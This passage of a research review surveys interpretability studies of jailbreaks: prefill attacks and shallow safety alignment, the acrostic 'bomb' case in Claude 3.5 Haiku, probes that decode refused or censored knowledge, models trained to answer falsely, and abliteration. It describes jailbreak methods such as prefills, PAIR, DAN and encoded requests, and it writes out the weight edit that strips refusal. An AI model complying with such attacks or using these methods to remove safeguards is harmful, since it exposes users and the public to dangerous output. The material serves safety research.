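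The evidence for non-linear features comes mainly from steering, where non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. Pushing activations towards predicted success nearly doubled the rate at which harmful requests succeeded, and pushing them the other way reduced compliance about as well as safety fine-tuning. The non-linear probes were only slightly better at prediction. When probes from one layer were tested on another, a small neural network was on average 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe.

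These probes show that a linear direction can miss information that affects whether the model complies. A low reading along a harmfulness direction may therefore mean either that the model no longer registers the harm or that it now encodes the harm in a form the direction does not capture. Because the probes predict jailbreak success, they do not show that harm itself has a non-linear representation.

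## Recognition of harm while the reply is being written

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, usually a phrase of agreement, and leaves the request unchanged. Because the request is not disguised, researchers can test whether a model can recognise harm and still comply. They can also read the model's activations during the reply, which may show that it recognises harm it missed in the prompt. These experiments again concern harm, and none checks whether the replies are true.

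### Why the reading of the prompt stays intact

A prefill comes after the whole prompt, and later tokens cannot affect the activations of earlier ones. The activations over the prompt and the output of any probe that reads them are therefore identical with and without the prefill. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, treats the unchanged probe output as a consequence of the model's structure, not as a discovery. Experiments can show whether that output was strong to begin with and why it does not lead to a refusal.

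### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, attribute the success of prefills to "shallow safety alignment", by which they mean that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. The probability that a model gives the harmful reply $y$ to the request $x$ is a product,

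$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi(y_2, y_3, \dots \mid x, y_1).$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering the first factor alone. An attacker who supplies $y_1$ bypasses that factor, and the second may still be high. Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise.

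Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have had no safety training. On the same harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens. When they started the base Llama-2-7B's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The chat version gave harmful replies 42.1 percent of the time when they prefilled its reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time when they prefilled 40. Fine-tuning the chat version on 256 examples that included harmful answers breaking off into a refusal cut these rates to 2.8 and 4.5 percent.

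Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *INSEP* (2026) trains refusal against 86 affirmative openings. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens. But Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that Claude Sonnet 4, which withstood short prefills better than most models, refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

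### A strong harm reading beside compliance

Shallow alignment describes a model's behaviour but not what the model registers internally. To investigate this, Kwon trained a probe on activations at the prompt's last token, using harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and ordinary instructions. The prefill was a short phrase of agreement.

| Model | Refusal rate without prefill | Refusal rate with prefill | Mean harm score of requests answered |
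|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.907 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

Harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered scored 0.975, while benign requests scored 0.055. The model had therefore strongly registered harm in requests it went on to answer. Refused requests scored about the same as answered ones, at 0.966, but this comparison is not very informative because the two groups consist of almost the same requests. The prefill left so few refusals that Kwon took the refused group from the run without a prefill. Most of the answers were also harmful in substance. In a sample of 50 replies, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those contained coherent harmful content.

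A weaker prefill, which only acknowledged the question, gave a more useful comparison, with the model refusing 41 of 70 harmful requests and answering 29. The model was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores, with an AUROC of 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. The harm reading therefore seems to influence the decision when the prefill allows the model to either answer or refuse, although 70 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

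Kwon's "harm" score could partly measure an intention to refuse, because the probe uses activations at the end of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues found reflect refusal more than harm. Results on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, are evidence against this. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59 percent of these questions, but their average harm score was only 0.225. A probe that simply measured refusal should have scored them much higher.

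### Where the prefill takes hold

Kwon next changed activations during the reply to see what would bring refusals back. Replacing the activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful prompts restored refusal completely, but so did replacing it with the average for benign prompts. Any large disruption at that point seems to stop the prefill from suppressing refusal, whether or not the new activation carries information about harm.

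A gentler intervention added only the harmfulness direction, at the positions of the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Refusals rose to 48 percent, compared with 14 percent for random directions of the same length. In a follow-up that varied the position, adding the direction over the first half of this window (the prefill and about seven generated tokens) restored 42 percent of refusals, about as many as the whole window did (41 percent). Adding it over the second half restored only 6 percent, even at double strength. The intervention has to include the prefill, since at most 3 percent of refusals came back when Kwon left those positions unchanged.

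Transplanting a fuller "refusal state" worked better. Kwon averaged activations over the early part of replies with and without the prefill and took the difference,

$$d = s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{attack}}.$$

Adding $d$ to the first half of new replies restored refusal in 74 percent of cases, while adding a random vector of the same length restored none. Adding $d$ raised refusals of benign requests only slightly, from 12 to 18 percent, so it did not make the model refuse everything. But $d$ is the difference between refusing and complying replies, so it may contain the decision to refuse as well as the recognition of harm. The result locates the decision but does not show that recognizing harm would be enough to cause a refusal.

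Kwon tested whether the prefill actively suppresses a safety mechanism or the model just continues the text it has. The experiment stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill, so they could no longer draw information from it directly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent and harmful content fell from 51 to 18 percent. Cutting an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect. In the base version, which has no safety training to suppress, the same intervention reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, and the control again changed nothing. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results.

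The prefill therefore works mostly through ordinary text continuation, but safety training also has some effect. When the cut made compliant words less likely, about 24 percent of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3 percent in the base model. The findings fit the suppressed-knowledge hypothesis, though "suppressed" here does not imply a dedicated mechanism that holds the knowledge down.

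The full set of causal tests covers only two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. In the 7B chat model, the prefill was less effective, and cutting attention to it reduced harmful content but did not bring back refusals. How far the mechanism extends to the largest models is unknown.

The probe also depends heavily on its training data. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on unsafe requests from another dataset with different phrasing. Adding a second source of harmful requests to the training data raised the scores, but it increased false alarms on harmless questions that sound dangerous from 12 to 64 percent. This sensitivity matters less for the prefill result, where the wording stays the same, than for any monitor built on the probe.

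In Kwon's exploratory tests on disguised requests, the harm reading persisted through role-play and changes of tense but collapsed for encodings that the models could not decode, such as Base64, Morse code and reversed text. That would fit the models not recognizing the harm in those requests. However, the results for individual encodings were not comparable between models, and a prediction that larger models would have a smaller blind spot failed when Kwon tested three sizes.

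### Reading harm from the reply itself

Even if the prompt-side reading fails, the reply may make the harm easier to recognise, because it spells out what the prompt concealed. The researchers behind *HARC* looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: harmful, benign and refusing. Because the models normally refused harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction to obtain harmful replies. They then computed two new directions, up to scaling:

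$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusing}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The contrast between prompt and reply is sharpest for PAIR, the attack in which a second model rewrites the request. In Llama, PAIR prompts had a negative harmfulness reading, but replies to them clustered with replies to plain harmful requests, as did replies to DAN, the unrestricted-assistant template. These replies also had high refusal readings, although the models were already complying. The researchers conclude that recognition of harm comes too late to change the course of the reply.

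The paper is inconsistent about CodeAttack, which disguises harmful requests as programming tasks. In the main analysis, the replies have a moderate harmfulness reading that separates them from benign ones. But in discussing the method's limitations, the paper describes the models as treating both the prompt and the reply as fully benign. It is therefore unclear whether the models ever recognise the harm in these replies.

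The reply-side readings also call for caution. The harmfulness direction separates harmful replies from benign replies about topics such as Roman history, so it may partly track dangerous subject matter. A better test would compare harmful replies with harmless ones about dangerous subjects. The researchers also plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong reading more likely.

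Zhang and colleagues, who tested the long prefills, had less success with ordinary reply tokens. Harmful and benign replies became harder to separate at the last generated token as the reply grew longer. They then inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the activations there. Linear probes on these activations reached more than 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out conversations. In Gemma-2-9B, a detector based on such a probe caught at least 99.7 percent of harmful 500-token prefills in each of four datasets, while the model alone refused at most 1.3 percent. Inserting the tokens and letting the model continue also restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95 percent, even after 500 tokens.

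This shows that the model can recognise the harm if prompted to start a new turn. It does not establish that the model registered the harm while writing, because the inserted tokens trigger new computation over the whole conversation. *HARC* provides more direct evidence on that point, since its readings come from the reply's own tokens. The two results are compatible if the signal is spread over several tokens or peaks at a few of them, so that the latest token alone is often uninformative.

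### Training recognition to trigger refusal

If a model recognises harm but fails to refuse, training could tie the two together. *HARC* is also the name of a fine-tuning method that does this. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful request, the method minimises

$$\max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{refuse}}),$$

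which reaches zero only when both similarities are at least 0.5. For harmless requests, it penalises positive values of either one. It applies these terms to both the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply, alongside ordinary refusal training and a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests.

GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the replies, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

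| Attack | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.785 | 0.008 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.788 | 0.005 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.213 | 0.000 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.688 | 0.242 |

The 8B model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous also fell from 10.9 to 3.5 percent, whereas refusal training alone on the same data raised it to 23.9 percent. CodeAttack was the hardest attack to stop, as one would expect if coupling can only strengthen an existing harm signal.

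Coupling at the reply is useful but not clearly necessary. Across three attacks on the 8B model, the average harmfulness score was 0.233 with all the training terms except coupling. It fell to 0.120 with coupling at the prompt, 0.113 with coupling at the reply and 0.120 with both. In Qwen, coupling at the prompt alone gave the lowest score. These gains don't prove that the original models recognised the harm, because the training pushes activations towards the harmfulness direction as well as the refusal direction. The protection is also easy to remove for an attacker who can retrain the model, which took about 160 harmful examples for the 8B model.

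### A harmful word that the model writes before recognising it

The clearest case of late recognition is one that Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make one. The model spelled out the word, wrote one sentence about how to make a bomb, and then refused to continue.

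To see why the model didn't refuse at once, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature (a learned pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable concept) contributes to the next token. Several pathways each extracted a letter and raised the probability of words containing it. Together these pathways produced "BOMB", but the model never combined the letters internally, so it had no representation of the word to recognise as harmful until it had written it.

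Writing the word "bomb" was still not enough to make the model refuse. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals became active, but only at about 30 and 10 percent of their maximum strength on a plain version of the request. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the instruction to make a bomb. When they activated a feature for making bombs at that token, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely outcome.

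The connection appeared when the model wrote "To make a bomb". The features for making bombs were then about 80 percent as strong as on the plain request, but the probability of switching to a refusal was only about 5 percent. Pressure to stay grammatical and consistent kept the model writing until the end of the sentence, where features that mark a new sentence helped it switch to a refusal. Asking the model to leave out punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

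The explanation for compliance changes within a single reply. While the model is spelling the word, its behaviour fits non-recognition. A few tokens later, it has recognised the request as harmful and continues anyway, which looks more like suppressed knowledge. This resembles the effect of a prefill, except that the model wrote the opening itself. A probe that read only the prompt would miss the recognition, and one that averaged over the whole reply would obscure the change.

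A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that refusal is not a reliable sign of recognition either. The model refused a prompt that contained the letters of "bomb" in order, separated by spaces, but the researchers found no features in the graph specific to making a bomb. When they changed the request to ask how to *detect* a bomb, the model still refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. The opening words of the refusal had committed the model to naming something it would refuse to do, much as the compliant opening had committed it to finishing its instructions. The cause of the refusal remains unclear because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from parts of the computation that the graph does not explain.

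## Refused and censored knowledge that can still be read from activations

When a model refuses a question, its activations may still contain the answer it would have given. If they do, a jailbreak would release something the model already represented, which fits the view that refusal suppresses knowledge. Otherwise, the model would have to make up an answer as it responds. Researchers have looked for hidden answers in chat models that decline sensitive questions and in Chinese models trained by their developers to censor political facts. Others have removed the refusal direction from a model and measured how this affects the truthfulness of its answers.

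### Predicting a jailbroken answer from a neutral sentence

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B) for numbers they often refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country or the percentage of people in an occupation who regularly lie at work. The questions covered 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The average refusal rate was 63 percent.

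They used two jailbreaks to get answers anyway. One put five questions about fictional countries or occupations, each answered with a random number, before the real question, and it worked every time. The other was a role-play template with an amoral character, which worked about 81 percent of the time.

The activations came from a separate run in which the model read only "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person. This sentence contains no hint of the question. Shrivastava and Holtzman recorded the vector over its last token at every layer and fitted a linear probe to predict the number that the jailbroken model had given. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the answers in a list $y$, the probe's weights are

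$$\hat w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y.$$

The constant $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit 222 countries perfectly and learn nothing general.

Each probe's score is the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the model's answers on held-out examples. This is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For Gemma-2-9B, most correlations were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. Correlations were lower for the smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. For the average IQ of a country, the correlation exceeded 0.8 across models. Probes worked less well for political leaders and invented people. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer that scored best on the held-out examples.

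The labels in this experiment are the model's own answers, because Shrivastava and Holtzman had no true values for most of these quantities. They note that many of the quantities are ill-defined or impossible to measure. A probe with a correlation of 0.9 may therefore be predicting a prejudice very accurately, and the correlation does not show whether the model registers its answer as true or false.

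A high correlation also doesn't prove that the model had an answer stored. Suppose a model has no estimate of national IQ and, when a jailbreak forces it to reply, bases its number on the country's wealth. A probe that detects wealth in the activations for the neutral sentence would predict these answers well, even though the model made them up only when asked.

### Stored answers or improvised ones

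Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on activations from the jailbreak prompts themselves. With the answered questions, this raised the correlation by more than 0.1 in almost every case. With the role-play template, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They acknowledge that the models may be confabulating, or inventing an answer in response to the particular jailbreak, but in their discussion they describe the improvement as surprisingly small and argue against this explanation.

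The improvement is hard to interpret. A jailbreak prompt contains the question, and by its last token the model is already preparing a reply, so a probe should do better there whether the model is retrieving a number or inventing one.

Base models provide a more informative test. They have not learned to refuse, so they answer the questions without a jailbreak. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes to predict the base models' answers from their activations, then applied the same probes unchanged to the chat models' activations to predict the jailbroken answers. For many attributes, especially those of countries, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. They often failed for political leaders and invented people, but the probes trained on the chat models were also weak there.

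This result is the study's best evidence for suppressed knowledge. What the probes detect was present before the model was trained to refuse, and later training did not move it. The result also makes pure confabulation less likely, since a number made up under one jailbreak should not match a different model's answer without a jailbreak. But the wealth example still applies, because a base model could make up an answer from the same information.

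To find out whether the models use this information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare pairs, for example which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of entity and turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each entity $i$ a score $s_i$ such that the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is as close as possible to

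$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

In Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for the IQ of occupations and for their percentage of women. Only IQ is a good example of refused knowledge, because the model had refused 80 percent of the IQ questions but only 10 percent of those about women.

The comparisons mainly show that the models' answers are consistent, although the abstract concludes that the models actively use the information. The probe learned to predict a jailbroken model's numbers, and the ranking came from the same jailbroken model's choices about the same attribute. If the numbers and choices agree, a probe that predicts the numbers will also predict the choices. Showing that the models use the information would require steering along the probe's direction and checking whether the choices change.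 The comparisons also required a jailbreak, so they do not establish that refused associations affect ordinary conversations such as career advice, a possibility the researchers raise.

### Models that deny political facts

Political censorship is a useful test case because the models' answers can be checked against documented facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open-weight Chinese models that refuse, deflect or make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models give false answers in ordinary use, and methods borrowed from jailbreaking elicit true ones. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) notes that censorship can also take the form of a fluent answer that favours the government's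 position.

Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 topics and sampled five answers to each from Qwen3-32B. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. They scored a refusal at 50 and a fabrication at 0, so this selection favours questions the model answers falsely over questions it always refuses. To establish the correct answers, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from the replies of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check those facts.

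Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of the facts in 37 percent of its answers to the 90 questions, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so in 45 percent. The researchers then tried several ways to elicit the truth. The table shows the percentage of facts that a model stated correctly more often than it contradicted, over ten answers to each question.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
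| Ordinary question | 68.8 | 26.5 |
| System prompt that calls for honesty or accuracy | 76.1 | 26.9 |
| Prefill of the model's reply | 77.4 | 36.7 |
| Plain text to continue, without the chat format | 85.1 | 60.9 |
| Sixteen truthfully answered questions before the real one | 85.9 | 49.7 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 39.5 |
| Removal of the refusal direction | 85.7 | 42.5 |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects | 77.3 | 73.2 |

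None of the training data or examples concerned the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the models. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods impair the model's ability to hide information, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model became more honest. Filling the context with random chat exchanges also helped, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Two of the methods also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score, a rating of accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100, rose from 15 to 83 when the model continued plain text and to 77 with the answered questions.

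DeepSeek's written reasoning also shows what its answers leave out, and such omissions can mislead without being false. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics led to an error or an empty reply. But 11.1 percent of the valid answers contained none of the topic's keywords, although those words appeared in the model's reasoning.

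Censorship also complicates the idea of a default belief, because these models learned to give false answers in their ordinary assistant role. When the pressure comes from training, removing an instruction or incentive from the prompt cannot restore a neutral setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who also tested probes on political censorship, accept training as another ground for attributing a belief to a model. The elicited answers suggest that the models did learn many of the facts in training, but they may simply be unsure about some of the questions.

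### Whether censored models register their false answers

The simplest test was to show a model one of its own answers, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. Casademunt and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on truthful and untruthful answers, where guessing would score 50 percent. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3 percent and the 8B model 83.2 percent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8 and 96.3 percent on the same tasks. Since the models can identify false answers when asked to check them, failure to recognize falsehoods is a poor explanation for most of the false answers they gave.

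Asking the 8B model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies was less reliable. It reported inaccuracies in 52 percent of its truthful answers and only 21 percent of its untruthful ones. The same model could identify most of these falsehoods when the answers appeared to be someone else's.

A correct judgment afterwards doesn't show what the model registered while it was answering, so they also tested linear probes. The training data consisted of 306 pairs. In each pair, the model made the same statement twice, once after an instruction to give accurate information and once after an instruction to give false information. The probes were then used to classify the censored answers:

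| Model | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true, but the probe's training data supports a weaker conclusion. The statement is identical in both halves of a pair, so the probe can learn only how the instruction changes the model's activations, not how true statements differ from false ones. When it flags a censored answer, the model may just be in a state similar to the one produced by an instruction to say something false.

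The two probes had AUROCs of about 0.8 on a set of role-played deceptions, but only 0.61 and 0.53 on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both scored about 0.55 on answers to the ten censored questions reserved for tuning, although ten questions are too few for a firm estimate. The probes may have separated the test answers partly by something other than truth, such as evasiveness or official phrasing. Testing them on true statements written in the same official style would be a useful control.

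### How to remove the refusal direction

Removing the refusal direction, one of the methods in the table of elicitation results, comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions by subtracting its mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from its mean activation on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and each of the closing tokens.

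They tested the candidate directions on separate instructions. Removing a good direction had to stop refusals of harmful requests, and adding it had to cause refusals of harmless ones. Removing it also had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the words that open a refusal.

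Let $\hat r$ be the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it from an activation $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x).$$

If $\hat r$ is (1, 0) and $x$ is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, so the model could never represent anything along that direction. The same result can be built permanently into the model by applying the subtraction to every weight matrix $W$ that adds to the activations:

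$$W' = W - \hat r\, \hat r^\top W.$$

This edit, often called abliteration, requires no harmful answers to train on and cost less than five dollars for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 percent of a standard set of harmful requests without its default system prompt and 22.6 percent with it. The original model complied with none of them.

Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues' later work is relevant here because it found that harm and refusal separate at different tokens, with refusal at the closing tokens. An adversarial suffix can also have a similar effect to the edit. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix shifted the attention of important components away from the harmful instruction and towards the suffix. The activations then had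 about as little of the refusal direction as they did for harmless requests. This analysis covers only one suffix and one small model.

### A small fall in truthfulness

The edit barely changed scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, but it consistently lowered TruthfulQA scores. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026; also known as *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*) reports the same pattern in two more models, shown in the last two rows of the table.

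| Model | TruthfulQA before (%) | TruthfulQA after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 50.8 |

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. A tendency to refuse may therefore help a model reject a popular falsehood. On this account, the edited model still has the correct information but gives it less often. Alternatively, the edit may have damaged the model's representation of truth.

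Removing the refusal direction is unlikely to damage a truth direction extensively unless the two are closely aligned. If their cosine similarity is $c$, the truth direction keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its length, which is 99.5 percent at a similarity of 0.1 and 87 percent at 0.5. This calculation covers only the direct effect of the edit, which could also disturb later computations that depend on the removed component.

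A self-published post from July 2026 compares a truth probe's accuracy with the models' answers before and after the edit. In a Qwen model, the probe's accuracy went from 0.873 to 0.867, while the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer to a false one fell from 0.499 to 0.463. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but in a Yi and a Gemma model the answers did not get significantly worse. When the models wrote their own answers, the share containing a falsehood rose from 18.6 to 30.6 percent in Qwen and did not rise in Gemma.

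These results favour the view that the models state the truth less often but have not forgotten it. However, they come from one edit of each model, and steady probe accuracy is only limited evidence. Accuracy would also hold steady if the probe had learned the typical wording of correct answers, and a probe refitted after the edit could succeed even if the information had moved within the model.

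Kabir and Tiganj compared abliteration with two kinds of harmful training: imitation of harmful replies, and reinforcement learning that rewards them. All three made the models comply with almost every harmful request. When asked whether those requests violated safety policy, the models trained by reinforcement learning judged them about as well as the originals, as did abliterated Llama. Abliterated Qwen did somewhat worse, and the models trained by imitation did much worse. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests and still recognise that they are harmful, but Kabir and Tiganj did not use truth probes to check whether the same holds for falsehood.

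They also asked about things that do not exist and measured how often the models went along with the question and made up information. Abliteration raised this rate from 61 to 76 percent in Qwen but lowered it from 16 to 13 percent in Llama. Reinforcement learning raised it to at least 97 percent in both. Further training Llama to admit when a request is impossible lowered its rate to 2 percent, though it still complied with harmful requests. So a model's tendency to make things up can change separately from its willingness to comply with harmful requests.

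The edit also changes how models express themselves in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a preregistered study of 21,600 decisions, found that abliterated models from two families were more optimistic and used fewer words of uncertainty. A model that hedges less could assert popular falsehoods more often even if what it represents as true has not changed. However, stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so the edit did not simply make the models more confident.

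Experiments that steer a model towards truth and measure refusal are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the lower scores come from an overlap between the truth and refusal directions. If the two directions pointed partly the same way, steering towards truth should strengthen refusal, but Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that it weakened refusal in Llama-3-8B. Their strongest steering raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 14.4 to 26.1 percent and the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8 to 74.8 percent. They traced this to attention heads, components that move information between tokens, some of which contribute both to refusals and to false answers. Mild steering had little effect on either measure, so the large rise in compliance may partly reflect general disruption.

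Removing refusal can make some reports more accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept inserted into their activations. Removing the refusal direction improved detection, after subtracting false alarms, in all five models. Each model's largest gain was between 15 and 58 percentage points, while removing a random direction mostly gave no improvement.

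Results from the censored models suggest that how removing the refusal direction (abliteration) affects truthfulness depends on what the refusals had been suppressing. The abliterated Qwen3-32B contradicted a known fact in 23 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for the original. In the 8B model, refusals almost disappeared and the model stated more correct facts, but the share of answers with a contradiction rose from 45 to 58 percent. The abliterated versions had also been lightly fine-tuned to repair damage from the edit. Casademunt and colleagues found that ordinary chat training can make a censored model more truthful, so removing the refusal direction may not account for the whole improvement in Qwen3-32B.

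## Models told or trained to answer falsely

A model may answer falsely because it was told to lie, was shown wrong examples in its prompt, or was rewarded for falsehoods in training. Experiments on these cases study only falsehood, not harm, using questions that have known answers and are mostly harmless. The same model answers many of them correctly in a neutral setting, so researchers can compare its activations when it answers truthfully and when it doesn't.

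In early studies, the middle layers often still contained the right answer when the output was wrong, which is consistent with suppressed knowledge. Some later studies reported that the representation of truth flips. However, a probe trained only on cases where the model answers truthfully may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, and its output would then flip even if the representation of truth did not.

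### Errors triggered by a name

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They made 96 of these "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Bob's errors follow simple rules. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's answer is yes if the city is east of Greenwich.

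They trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With $A$ as the probe's AUROC for the correct answer, they measured success as

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75 percent, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

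A model might need to work out the right answer to produce the wrong one. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, which is hard to check without working out the correct sum. But the hemisphere rule depends on longitude, so the model could apply it without knowing the latitude. The best method still recovered 92 percent of the gap on hard hemisphere questions, so the model seems to have kept representing the correct answer even when it didn't need it to give the false one.

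These figures come from the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at its best layer. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. The later layers still held the information, since a new probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. Mallen and colleagues also noted that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, because the two are the same in those prompts.

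### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, misled models without retraining them by filling the prompt with up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. The labels were either all correct or all consistently wrong, with every positive review marked negative and vice versa. The wrong labels lowered accuracy, and the models increasingly chose the label that fit the false pattern instead of making random errors.

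To see how the wrong answer developed, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final decoding step to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

LayerNorm rescales the activation, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score for every next token. This method requires no training on labels, so it avoids the ambiguity that Mallen and colleagues noticed. It is also a stricter test than a probe, because the answer must lie along a direction that the model itself decodes.

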